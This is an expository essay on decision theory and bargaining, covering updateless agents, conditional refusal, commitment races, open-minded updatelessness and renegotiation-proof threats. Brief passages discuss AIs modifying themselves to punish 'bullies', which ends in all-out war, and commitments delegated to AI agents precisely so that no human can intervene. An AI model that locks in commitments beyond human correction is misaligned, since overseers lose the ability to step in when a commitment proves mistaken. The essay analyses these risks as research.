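An updateless agent therefore adopts conditional refusal. Compare it with an agent that has the same wants and the same prior but reconsiders after each observation:

1. Before meeting anyone, both agents can work out that conditional refusal is worth 0.80 and always sharing is worth 0.35.
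2. A counterpart demands everything. Both agents know that they will now get −3 by resisting and 0 by yielding.
3. The reconsidering agent compares those two numbers and yields. The updateless agent does what its policy prescribes for a full demand, and resists.
4. Opportunists foresee this, so they demand everything from the reconsidering agent and share with the updateless one. The first averages 0.35 and the second 0.80.

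The rule doesn't guarantee such a peaceful policy, because the policy it selects depends on the prior. Conditional refusal is better than always sharing if there are more than three opportunists for every stubborn agent, and better than always demanding everything if there is more than one refuser for every four opportunists.

### When yielders drift in

A population of only conditional refusers is well protected against stubborn agents. The refusers share with each other and get 1 each, while a stubborn newcomer gets −3 in each encounter. Without such policies, stubborn agents could grow to a quarter of the population.

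However, yielders also get 1 among refusers, so selection doesn't remove them, and their numbers may drift upwards by chance. If they make up a fraction *a* of the population, a stubborn newcomer gets 2 from each yielder and −3 from each refuser, for an average of 5*a* − 3. This exceeds the residents' payoff of 1 once yielders pass 80% of the population. At 90%, the newcomer averages 1.5.

If stubborn agents keep turning up, yielders do better than refusers and don't have to rely on chance. A yielder that meets a stubborn agent gets 0, while a refuser gets −3. If one meeting in a thousand is with a stubborn agent, refusers earn an average of 0.003 less per meeting than yielders. Everyone benefits when refusers deter stubborn agents, but only the refusers bear the losses from fighting.

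### Resisting one demand in five

Refusers can deter full demands and lose much less by resisting only some of the time. If a refuser resists a full demand with probability *r* and otherwise gives way, the demander gets 2 − 5*r* on average. Sharing would get it 1, so a full demand is worse for it than sharing once *r* is above 20%. A refuser that resists just over 20% of full demands loses about 0.6 per encounter with a stubborn agent, instead of the 3 it would lose by always resisting.

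Smaller demands require less resistance. If somebody demands an amount *x* between 1 and 2, the refuser must resist with a probability above (*x* − 1)/(*x* + 3). The table gives the probabilities at which the demander would just break even.

| Amount demanded | Chance of resisting | Refuser's average | Refuser's payoff if it always gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4.8% | 0.62 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 11.1% | 0.11 | 0.5 |
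| 2 | 20% | −0.6 | 0 |

This helps when the other side is sincere but has a different idea of fairness. Somebody who believes they deserve 1.2 would always end up fighting an agent that resisted every unequal demand. With graded resistance, the two reach a deal about 95% of the time, and the demander still gains nothing by asking for more than half.

The principle comes from Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. An agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In his example, two agents play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The fair result is 12 points each, and they get 8 each if they never cooperate. An agent should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other side 14, since accepting would reward the other side for insisting on it. It can accept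 10 for itself and 11 for the other side, because nobody would adopt a skewed idea of fairness to get 11 instead of 12.

Yudkowsky suggests that each side work down a list of compromises that are progressively worse for both, such as 100–100, 98–99 and 96–98, until the two sides meet. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised and generalised the proposal. Random resistance has the same effect on incentives even if no such compromises are available. The agent rejects an offer more often the less fair it is, so unfair offers earn less on average. A commenter on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes this as the typical way to enforce fairness.

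However, refusers that resist barely more than 20% of full demands can keep stubborn agents out only if there are almost no yielders. If yielders make up a fraction *a* of the population, a full demand meets resistance with probability *r*(1 − *a*), which must stay above 20% to keep stubborn agents out. Refusers that resist a quarter of full demands can do this until yielders reach 20% of the population, and refusers that resist 40% can do it until yielders reach half. Resisting less often reduces refusers' losses, which slows the spread of yielders, but it also means that fewer yielders are enough to let stubborn agents back in.

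### An evolutionary test

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated agents competing in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators got 7 each and two defectors got 4 each, while a lone defector got 10 and its victim got 1. The population of 10,000 started with equal numbers of agents that always cooperated, agents that always defected, and agents that followed functional decision theory. The defectors represented causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its action will cause. Each agent saw a signal of its opponent's type, which was correct 90% of the time.

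The functional agents worked out that they should cooperate when the signal identified their opponent as one of them, and defect otherwise. In the first generation they averaged 6.8, against 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators, and they went on to dominate. In further runs, they still dominated when the signal was about 65% accurate. At 60% or below, they never found cooperation worth the risk, so they behaved like defectors and spread at the same rate. They also won after starting as a small minority, but only if random mutations kept changing some agents' types. Without mutations, the defectors kept their initial lead of about nine to one.

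Topper also considers a hitchhiker stranded in a desert. A driver will rescue him only if the driver expects him to pay $1,000 once they reach town, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. If the driver reads his intentions correctly 70% of the time, a hitchhiker who would pay has an expected loss of $300,700, and one who wouldn't has an expected loss of $700,000. Topper simulated an equivalent game with random payoffs and a random accuracy above 50%. Functional agents quickly took over in three of the first six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was about 69%.

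None of these games involves threats or bargaining, so they are only indirect evidence about the contest over the prize. Unlike conditional refusers, Topper's functional agents cheat anyone who always cooperates. In the running example, a habit like this would stop yielders from drifting into the population, because they would get 0 instead of 1, but it would also leave the most harmless agents with nothing. Moreover, yielders and refusers behave identically until somebody makes a full demand, and a full demand is worth making only if the target is more than 80% likely to be a yielder.

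### Is it rational to follow through?

A policy of refusal is meant to prevent full demands. If a full demand arrives anyway, resisting can't undo it and only leaves the agent 3 worse off. Many philosophers conclude that resisting would then be irrational, even if it was sensible to adopt the policy.

In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers someone $1 million to intend, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make them ill for a day. If they form the intention, they will have the money by morning, whether or not they later drink the toxin. They know tonight that they will have no reason to drink it by the afternoon, so it is hard to see how they could form the intention. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out one answer, which is that tonight the person can either intend to do what is best for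 them tomorrow or intend not to, and it is rational to form whichever intention has the better expected outcome.

But Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues that a rational intention doesn't make the act rational. He imagines two people on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other becomes someone who ignores threats, reasonably expecting to be better off that way. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. Parfit thinks it would be irrational for the second to ignore this threat and die for a coconut.

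Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the threat would be rational. Later he held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to think that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit replied with a case in which the disposition has already saved the person's life once and a rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut would soon lead to freedom. On Gauthier's revised view, it still seemed rational to ignore the threat and die. He could have required the disposition to be useful at the moment of acting, but then it would also be rational to break a promise whenever one could do so secretly and profitably. That would have undermined his defence of keeping agreements.

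MacAskill's objection to functional decision theory is similar, with more extreme numbers. An agent must choose between two boxes and can see a bomb in the left one. Taking the left box means burning to death, and taking the right costs $100. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected the agent to choose the right box. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, because agents with that policy almost never find a bomb and so almost always save $100. MacAskill thinks this is plainly wrong for an agent that can see the bomb.

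The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz questions the standard that produces such advice. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he discusses a choice between taking one or both of two transparent boxes, where one contains $1,000 and the other contains $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to leave the $1,000. Schwarz agrees that people who take one box usually end up much richer, but he still thinks taking both is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, he argues that agents control only their present choice and should treat their future acts like someone else's. The best plan may therefore include acts that are irrational when the time comes.

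Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had. An agent that does so gets the benefits of commitment without needing advance warning or a binding device. They would also find it strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that people should hide from their loved ones. They accept that a refuser loses the $1,000,000 if the blackmailer misjudges them, but defend the policy by its average results.

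As for control, they argue that in a deterministic world an agent can only ever take one action, so an agent that chooses by imagining different actions is in much the same position as one that imagines different outputs of its decision function. They concede a large gap in their theory, since nobody has a general method for working out which facts depend on a decision function's output.

The case against stubborn agents doesn't depend on settling most of this. Parfit agrees that it can be rational to become a threat-ignorer, and denies only that it must then be rational to ignore the threat. An agent whose refusal is irrational in his sense deters demands just as well. But the dispute matters for an agent that is open to argument, because counterparts may hold out if they expect someone like Schwarz to persuade it to yield. Parfit also accepts that a disposition may be harder to acquire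 if one believes that acting on it would be irrational.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an agent using functional decision theory would not want to switch to another theory, because it would expect the change to attract blackmail. This protects the policy only while the agent still accepts functional decision theory. An agent that wants to keep its values revisable may therefore need to keep its way of making decisions closer to fixed.

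### What others need to see

In the running example, a counterpart does better to share if it thinks the chance of resistance is above 20%. An agent that resists every full demand can therefore deter a counterpart that is only 25% sure of facing a refuser. If the agent resists 40% of full demands, the counterpart has to be more than half sure. If it resists just over 20%, the counterpart has to be almost certain. An agent that wants to resist less often therefore needs a policy that others can recognise more easily.

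Yielders also have a motive to pose as refusers. A convincing impostor gets 1 from opportunists, as a refuser does, but gets 0 from stubborn agents instead of the refuser's −3. Parfit made the same point about trust, arguing that it would be best to seem trustworthy and then break promises whenever doing so was beneficial. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this, because they can't always hide their intentions while negotiating. Topper offers poker as evidence, since studying an opponent's face would have little point if it revealed nothing.

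A record of past fights is limited evidence that an agent is firm, since a flexible agent can also fight to protect its reputation until its last encounter, when its reputation no longer matters.

Software might settle the question more directly. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before playing a single game. The paper uses a logic for reasoning about mathematical proofs to build programs that can cooperate even when their code differs, and that never cooperate with a program that defects. Like conditional refusers, these programs respond to what the other side will do, whatever its type.

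*Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium* traces proposals for such mutual transparency back to 1984. It also points out that games with cooperative equilibria usually have many different equilibria, and that strategies from different ones typically fail to cooperate with each other. Two parties can therefore see each other's policies and still fail to cooperate. A large neural network's bargaining policy is also not stated in any line of code, so counterparts would have to infer it from tests or past conduct.

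The case for rewriting one's values depended on others being unable to inspect how an agent decides. If others can inspect this, a refuser gains no credibility by changing its values.

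## How fixed policies can still trap an agent

An updateless agent can keep its commitments without fixing its values, but its policy still depends on the beliefs it held when it chose that policy. If those beliefs were wrong, the agent may keep losing fights long after it has learned enough to recognize the mistake. Competition can make this more likely by rewarding agents that choose their policies early, when they still know little.

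### Committing before thinking

*The Commitment Races problem* concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them both bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone they expect to give in, and give in to any threat they believe, whatever led up to it. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can take most of what is at stake, so each wants to commit before it learns what the other has done.

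Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each knew about the other when it committed, not on clock time. An agent that works out, just by thinking, that its rival will never yield has the same reason to back down as one that sees the rival refuse. An agent may therefore prefer to commit before thinking about its rival at all.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could miss the danger, because they would be committing before they had done the thinking that reveals it. Becoming updateless early is especially risky because it amounts to making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he hadn't been able to bind himself. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

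A race to commit can start even when commitments are unreliable. Suppose two agents can each try to bind themselves to demanding the whole of a prize worth 2, and each attempt works with probability *q*. An agent whose attempt fails is willing to share. A fight only destroys the prize, so both get 0. If the other side's attempt works, an agent gets 0 whether or not it has bound itself. If the other side's attempt fails, the agent gets 2 if it has bound itself and 1 if it hasn't. Both agents therefore try, and they fight with probability *q*², which is 81% if attempts work 90% of the time. If a fight instead leaves each side with −3, trying against a rival that is also trying is worthwhile only if *q* is below 25%, the same limit as for Schelling's oath-takers.

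People may also give up control to make their commitments believable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which is a reason to delegate them to AI agents. But then nobody can step in if the commitment was a mistake.

### Two ideas of bullying

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs think for a while about commitment races, and then each modifies itself to punish bullies severely. One AI counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

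Both solutions are standard definitions of a reasonable deal. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two agents' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the running example, both solutions give equal shares. They differ if the second agent can use at most half of the prize and both agents get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution still gives each agent 1, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent two thirds of its maximum, which is 1.33 for the first and 0.67 for the second.

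If the first AI follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they ask for 1.33 and 1, which together exceed the prize by 0.33. Each believes that its own demand is reasonable and that the other is a bully. If they fight and each loses 3, they lose 6 in total over a difference of 0.33. If each had adopted the other's definition, they would have asked for 1 and 0.67, leaving 0.33 of the prize unclaimed.

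Neither AI set out to exploit anyone. Both resemble conditional refusers, but a refuser needs a standard for deciding which demands to refuse. This difficulty is easy to miss in the running example, where an equal split is the obvious standard.

### Deciding in advance what to respond to

An updateless agent doesn't need to avoid information, since its policy can already specify how to use it. But it must decide in advance which of its actions will depend on which information. Making its behaviour depend on what a rival does lets the agent adapt to a rival that really won't back down, but also lets the rival steer it. Ignoring what the rival does removes both possibilities. The better choice depends on which rivals the agent is likely to meet, which it has to estimate from its prior.

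Learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore doesn't avoid the problem. That decision would depend on what the agent had learned, so a rival could still influence the decision.

The figures below are for three updateless agents that want the same thing and follow the same rule, but start from different priors. As before, opportunists demand everything only from agents that would give in.

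| Agent | Stubborn | Refusers | Opportunists | Value of always sharing | Value of conditional refusal | Value of always demanding all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 35% | 60% | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| C | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.50 | −0.20 | −2.00 |

Agent A adopts conditional refusal, B demands everything and C always shares. A and C don't fight, and B takes the whole prize from C. When A meets B, they fight and each lose 3. By then each may know exactly what the other will do, but neither can change its action in response under its policy, so B has become a stubborn agent even though none of its values are fixed.

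Greater intelligence might not prevent this, because smarter agents can find better ways to gain an advantage over each other as well as better ways to coordinate. As an AI improves at Go, for example, it finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself.

### Rewarding compatible policies

Defenders of updatelessness doubt that capable agents would get caught in such races. Against agents that use graded resistance, for instance, an unfair demand earns less than a fair one no matter how early someone committed to it, so there is no advantage in committing first.

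But the other side can use the same method, punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own, and punishing larger differences more. Each side then gives the other an incentive to change its idea of fairness. If both have decided not to respond to such incentives, they end up punishing each other.

A more detailed proposal treats the choice of a decision-making method as a move in the game. Suppose two parties write programs to negotiate for them. Each program first looks for a joint plan that both sides consider best overall. If there isn't one, it caps the other side's expected payoff at what that side would have received under the program's own standard for a good outcome, minus a penalty that shrinks as the other side's policy becomes more compatible. Within that cap, it does as well as it can for its owner. The other party therefore does best by writing a program that is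 compatible and easy to understand.

For the AIs with different ideas of bullying, the limits would be 1 for the first and 0.67 for the second. They would waste at least a sixth of the prize, plus whatever they lost to penalties, but that is far better than losing 3 each. The waste grows as their ideas of fairness diverge. The proposal also relies on counterparts responding to incentives, which an agent doesn't do if it committed without considering how others would react.

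*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* works through a similar scheme for dividing a pie. Both sides commit before looking at each other's commitments. Suppose each demands 51% and commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%. Each also commits to destroying another 0.5% of the pie, out of the other's share, for every 1% by which its own final share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each, so demands that exceed the pie by 2% waste 6% of it. Without the extra penalty, either side could safely demand 70% in the hope that the other would give in, because at worst it would keep the 49% the other had left for it.

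Larger misjudgements lead to heavy losses under this rule. If both sides demanded 60%, each would get 20%, and if both demanded two thirds, neither would get anything.

The author later found a possibly fatal flaw in the claim that committing before looking removes the advantage of being immovable. An agent could add an exception to its commitment, promising to yield to anyone who became immovable without knowing about the exception. This would save it from some fights without giving anyone who predicted the exception a reason to become immovable. But if many agents reasoned this way, those that had blindly made themselves immovable would win after all. The author still thinks the scheme might stop small overlaps from turning into disasters.

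Another suggestion is that agents should update on what they work out by reasoning, and be updateless only about what they observe. They would then have no reason to avoid thinking. However, an agent would give way if it worked out that its rival was immovable, so rivals could still gain by becoming immovable before they had thought much.

Agents could also act on a shared prior, such as the one they would have had before knowing who they were or what they wanted. Reasoning from that prior, they would want to avoid a destructive race. But suppose there are five natural ways to define the prior, each of which favours somebody. The agents can then race to commit to one of the five.

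These proposals would make fights rarer or less costly if enough agents adopted compatible versions of them. But we still lack a reason to expect that agents with different priors would do so before committing to something else. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but finds several common arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident.

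### When a prior gets in the way of learning

A prior can cause trouble for an agent even without a rival. In counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent pays $100 after losing a coin toss because the same policy would have earned it $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a version in which the predictor returns every week with the same offer about the same toss. If the agent had won, it would have received $10,000 every week. Its calculation never changes, so it pays $100 a week forever. After 100 weeks, it has paid $10,000 for the benefit of a world it knows isn't real.

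An odd hypothesis in the prior can trap an agent in a similar way. Suppose an agent initially expects a 50% chance of ending up in a world run by lizards, who richly reward anyone whose policy elsewhere is to update in the ordinary way. Even when it is plainly on Earth, it will refuse the predictor's offer because the lizards reward that policy. The updateless agent in Dai's urn example learned without difficulty because its prior contained nothing like this. But an agent that has to find out what kind of world it lives in needs a broad prior, which will probably include some very strange worlds.

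One possible remedy is to choose the policy using a prior that lags behind the agent's knowledge but is eventually updated on every observation. The agent would pay the predictor for a while and then stop. In the contest over the prize, it might resist a rival that won't back down for some time and then give way, so a rival that knew how long this took could wait.

Another problem is that an agent that expects to update later has a reason to rewrite itself now so that it won't. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* replies that nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. This reply is now somewhat weaker, because *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results about when agents preserve their properties over time, covering several versions of updateless decision theory.

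A better argument for letting the prior change is that an agent may not know which prior it ought to use. Suppose people want to give an AI their own prior but can't tell which of two candidates matches their beliefs. They would want the AI to find out and then use the right one, especially if a permanent compromise between the two would lead to catastrophe.

### Discovering that stubborn agents exist

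Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, consider an agent whose prior leaves out some possibility entirely. When an *open-minded* agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have started with if it had known of that possibility. It then switches to the policy that is best under this revised prior, as far as its past actions still allow. A *closed-minded* agent keeps its original policy.

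Macé and colleagues use a game of Chicken, but their idea also works in the running example. Suppose an agent believes that three of every eight counterparts are refusers and the other five are opportunists. Conditional refusal would get it a payoff of 1 from each of them, so it adopts that policy.

1. A counterpart demands everything. The agent had thought this impossible, since refusers share and opportunists don't make full demands of somebody who will resist.
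2. It occurs to the agent that some counterparts might demand everything no matter how others respond.
3. The agent asks how common it should have thought such stubborn agents were before it met this one. Suppose it settles on 20%, which leaves 30% refusers and 50% opportunists.
4. Under this prior, conditional refusal is worth 0.2 on average and always sharing is worth 0.3. The agent gives way and gets 0 instead of −3.

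If the agent had settled in the third step on 5% as the share of stubborn counterparts, conditional refusal would have been worth 0.80 and sharing 0.36, so it would have resisted and lost 3. With three refusers for every five opportunists, the two policies are equally good when about 17% of counterparts are stubborn.

An agent that updated in the ordinary way would yield at either percentage, because only a stubborn agent would make a full demand of a refuser. The open-minded agent gets a new idea from the demand but doesn't treat the demand as evidence when choosing its policy, so it can stay firm after learning that stubborn agents exist, as long as it thinks they are rare.

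There is no agreed way to choose the percentage. A popular rule called reverse Bayesianism keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same, as the example does, but it doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is. Some philosophers also reject it as a general rule, because a new possibility can change how plausible the old ones look. Schipper (2025) proposes an extension in which an agent with slight doubts about its prior may drop it altogether.

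Macé and colleagues suggest considering the processes that produce counterparts, such as evolution, which would make the models of selection relevant. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of them says that the original proposal also allowed agents to revise their priors after reflecting on how to set them.

### Can others exploit an open mind?

An opportunist that foresees this will demand everything, because its demand will make the agent think of stubborn agents and give way. Macé and colleagues accept that open-minded agents can be exploited this way, but argue that open-mindedness may still be the best policy available. For example, 20% of counterparts might be stubborn and 50% opportunists, and yielding might lose the agent 1 against each opportunist but save it 3 against each stubborn agent. On average, yielding would then lose the agent 0.5 and save it 0.6 per encounter.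 An agent that had known about stubborn agents from the beginning would have accepted the same trade.

The gain depends on the estimate being about right. If only 5% of counterparts are stubborn but the agent thinks 20% are, it loses 0.44 per encounter by being open-minded.

Critics object that agents racing to commit may end up racing to influence what others take seriously. An agent could behave bizarrely so that its rivals start to allow for bizarre behaviour and adjust to it. Defenders reply that revising a prior differs from updating on evidence, because others gain only by making the agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start.

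This reply works if the agent's estimate of how common stubborn agents are doesn't depend on the demand that made it think of them. If a convincing display of madness sways the agent, it will overestimate how common they are, and rivals can profit from staging such displays. The defence against exploitation therefore depends on how the agent sets its new prior, which is the unsettled part of the theory.

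Macé and colleagues also describe an *unexploitable* version, in which the agent keeps its original policy whenever a revision would let others exploit it. In the example, the agent would keep resisting and average 0.2 instead of 0.3 by its own revised estimate. They reject this version because it puts avoiding exploitation ahead of doing well.

Even an open-minded agent could have reasons to become closed-minded. Staying open-minded may take more computation, or the agent may expect it to lead to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse. Other agents may also treat it differently, since a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate and therefore a more effective commitment. This could bring back the advantage of stubbornness, because counterparts that couldn't tell how an agent would revise its policy might hold out against it for that reason alone.

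### What stays fixed and what stays open

| Version | What stays fixed | What the agent can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | The prior and the policy chosen from it | Its actions, where the policy already makes them depend on what it observes |
| Open-minded | The practice of choosing policies without treating observations as evidence | The possibilities it considers, how likely it thinks they were at the start, and its policy |
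| Unexploitable | The same practice, and the original policy wherever a revision would let others exploit it | The possibilities it considers, its prior, and the rest of its policy |
| Updateless with a delay | The practice of choosing policies from a prior that lags behind its knowledge | Its prior, which eventually takes in every observation, and its policy |

Each version ranks policies by the agent's values, and the basic updateless rule uses the values the agent has at the start. An agent whose values later changed could therefore be stuck with a plan that served its old ones. Macé and colleagues leave open whether open-mindedness should extend to values.

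An agent could avoid this by fixing only how it bargains, as a conditional refuser can, and leaving open what it bargains for. It could also choose a policy that allows its values to change, but it would use its present values to decide which changes to allow.

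## Renegotiation-proof threats and agreements

An agent that would never abandon its policy alone might still abandon it by agreement with its opponent. Two agents about to fight over the prize each expect to lose 3, so if they can talk first, they have good reason to call off the fight and share the prize equally. But a counterpart that expects every fight to be called off this way may as well always demand the whole prize, since it gets 2 from anyone who gives in and 1 from anyone who resists.

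Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, give a classroom example of the same problem. A teacher announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, so everyone would be happy to cancel the test. Pupils who expect this have little reason to study.

A *renegotiation-proof* threat is one the parties would never agree to drop. The usual test of a threat in game theory is weaker, since it requires only that no party would want to back out alone.

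### Forgiving a cheat

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture notes by the economist Debraj Ray (2006), gives a small example in which two players play the same game twice. In each round they can cooperate fully and get 4 each, cooperate partly and get 3 each, or end up in a bad outcome and get 1 each. A player who cheats on full cooperation gets 5. Neither player can gain by deviating alone from partial cooperation or from the bad outcome.

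Suppose they agree to cooperate fully in the first round and partly in the second, with the bad outcome in the second round if anybody cheats. Cheating gains a player 1 and then loses them 2, so it leaves them worse off if the second round matters nearly as much as the first. But once somebody has cheated, both players prefer 3 to 1. If they can talk again, they will probably settle on 3, and the cheater then loses nothing in the second round. Because they can't commit to the bad outcome, they can't get 4 in the first round.

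Farrell and Maskin turned this into a definition for indefinitely repeated games in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989). They start with a plan that no player would want to depart from alone, whatever has happened so far. The plan is *weakly renegotiation-proof* if the rest of it is never worth strictly less to both players after one history than after another. If it were, the players could agree to carry on as though the better history had occurred. Bernheim and Ray independently proposed the same idea in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games* (1989).

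This test compares a plan only with itself, so some poor plans pass. Always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma passes because the future is equally bad after every history. Farrell and Maskin's stronger test also rules out a plan if both players would at some point prefer a different weakly renegotiation-proof plan. In some games, however, no plan passes the stronger test.

### One round of penance

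In Ray's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The same two players play the game repeatedly, and each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now. The discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for more patient players.

The best-known way to sustain cooperation is to threaten that one act of cheating will end it for good. A cheater then gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. With a discount factor of δ, those later losses are worth δ/(1 − δ) today, so cheating brings no net gain if δ is at least 1/2. But the punishment gives each player, including the victim, 1 per round instead of 2, so both would agree to start cooperating again.

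Penance avoids this. After cheating, the offender cooperates for one round while the victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating.

| | Round of cheating | Next round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if nobody cheats | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheater who does penance | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |

For the plan to work, three things must hold:

1. Cheating must not pay. It gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, so it doesn't pay if 2δ ≥ 1.
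2. The offender must be willing to do penance. If it defects instead, it gets 1 rather than 0, but it still has to do penance in the following round, when it would otherwise have got 2. This again gains 1 and loses 2δ.
3. The victim must be willing to punish. It gets 3 by doing so and would get 2 by forgiving, so it will turn down any plea for mercy.

Penance therefore sustains cooperation whenever δ is at least 1/2. It is also renegotiation-proof, because the offender would like to skip it but the victim wouldn't. No other punishment could sustain constant cooperation between less patient players. A player who always defects gets at least 1 in every round, so no punishment can be worse than permanent mutual defection, which also sustains cooperation only when δ is at least 1/2.

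When Joseph Farrell proposed the concept in 1983, he conjectured that only constant defection would be renegotiation-proof in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed instead that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself, using punishments that benefit the punisher. A reviewer of the published version, *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), called Farrell's conjecture "spectacularly wrong". Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, accepted the correction and noted that renegotiation-proofness doesn't require players to be any more patient in this game.

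Penance also works in the contest over the prize if the same two agents keep meeting. An agent that demands everything from a sharer gets 2 instead of 1. If it must then share for two rounds while the other agent takes the whole prize, it loses 1 in each round, so it doesn't gain from the demand when δ + δ² ≥ 1, or δ is at least about 0.62. The offender will accept the penance because it would lose 3 by resisting. Nobody fights, and none of the prize is wasted. Yudkowsky's compromises also discourage greed, but they leave both sides a little worse off, whereas penance gives the victim whatever the offender loses.

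In a single encounter there is no later round for penance, so the settlement has to penalize the demander. For example, two agents about to fight could agree that the one who demanded everything gets 0.5 and the one who resisted gets 1.5. A full demand is then worse than sharing if the chance of resistance is above two thirds. When resistance led to a fight, a 20% chance was enough. Software could agree on terms like these automatically after a bargain fails.

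None of this affects a stubborn agent much. It keeps demanding everything when it should be doing penance, so a victim that tries to collect gets −3 instead of 2 and has no reason to insist on the punishment.

### When the victim can't profit

Farrell and Maskin worked out in general which outcomes patient players can sustain. Roughly, there must be a punishment for each player during which that player gets less than under the agreement, however it responds, and the other player gets at least as much as under the agreement. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly more demanding conditions.

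Some games have few suitable punishments. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that collude to earn the highest possible joint profit. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the agreement can be renegotiation-proof only if each gets more than a ninth of the profit. If they compete on price, each must get almost a third. A firm with a small share has little to lose, and its rival must still get at least its current large share during any punishment. In a variant of stone-paper-scissors where both players lose if they choose the same thing, no punishment is possible.

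In the running example, renegotiation-proofness doesn't rule out the lopsided deals that stubborn agents want. Either agent can punish the other by taking the whole prize while the other shares, so even a split of 1.9 and 0.1 can be renegotiation-proof if both agents are patient enough.

Ray describes a case in which punishments work only some of the time, so cooperation in a long relationship breaks down at intervals. A lender chooses which of two projects a borrower may invest in. The lender earns the same from both, but the borrower earns more from one, so the lender can threaten to punish default with the worse project and gains nothing by relenting. This threat supports larger loans in periods further from the end of the relationship. But the worse project can absorb only a limited amount of money. Once loans exceed that amount, the punishment would hurt the lender too and both would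 drop it, so the loan one period earlier falls back to its smallest size.

Economists disagree about how readily people would forgive cheating. *Reneging and Renegotiation* assumes that players distrust new promises from someone who has cheated. This makes a fresh start less attractive, and in some games it allows much more cooperation than the 1989 definitions do. In other games, the assumption rules out efficient outcomes, however patient the players are. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* treats a proposal to renegotiate as a move in the game, which other players can punish. Threats that hurt both sides may then survive because nobody dares to suggest dropping them. For example, a group might keep its threats credible by treating any talk of compromise as treason.

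### Contracts with a delegate

Many real commitments are contracts with someone outside the dispute. Schelling's house buyer made a bet with a third party, and companies hire managers or negotiators on terms that make them tougher than the owners would be. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) contrasts such contracts with capital investment. A firm can't recover the money it has sunk into a factory, but the parties to a contract can cancel it as soon as both would gain.

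*Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (Dewatripont, 1988) studies a firm that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. The firm promises its workers high severance pay, which makes it expensive to lay them off. A potential competitor can then expect the firm to keep producing a lot, and may decide to stay away. But if the competitor enters anyway and can't easily leave, the high output no longer serves a purpose. The firm and its workers would both gain by waiving the severance pay, cutting output and dividing the savings. If both know how large the savings are, they will reach a deal. The competitor can foresee this, so the contract doesn't deter it.

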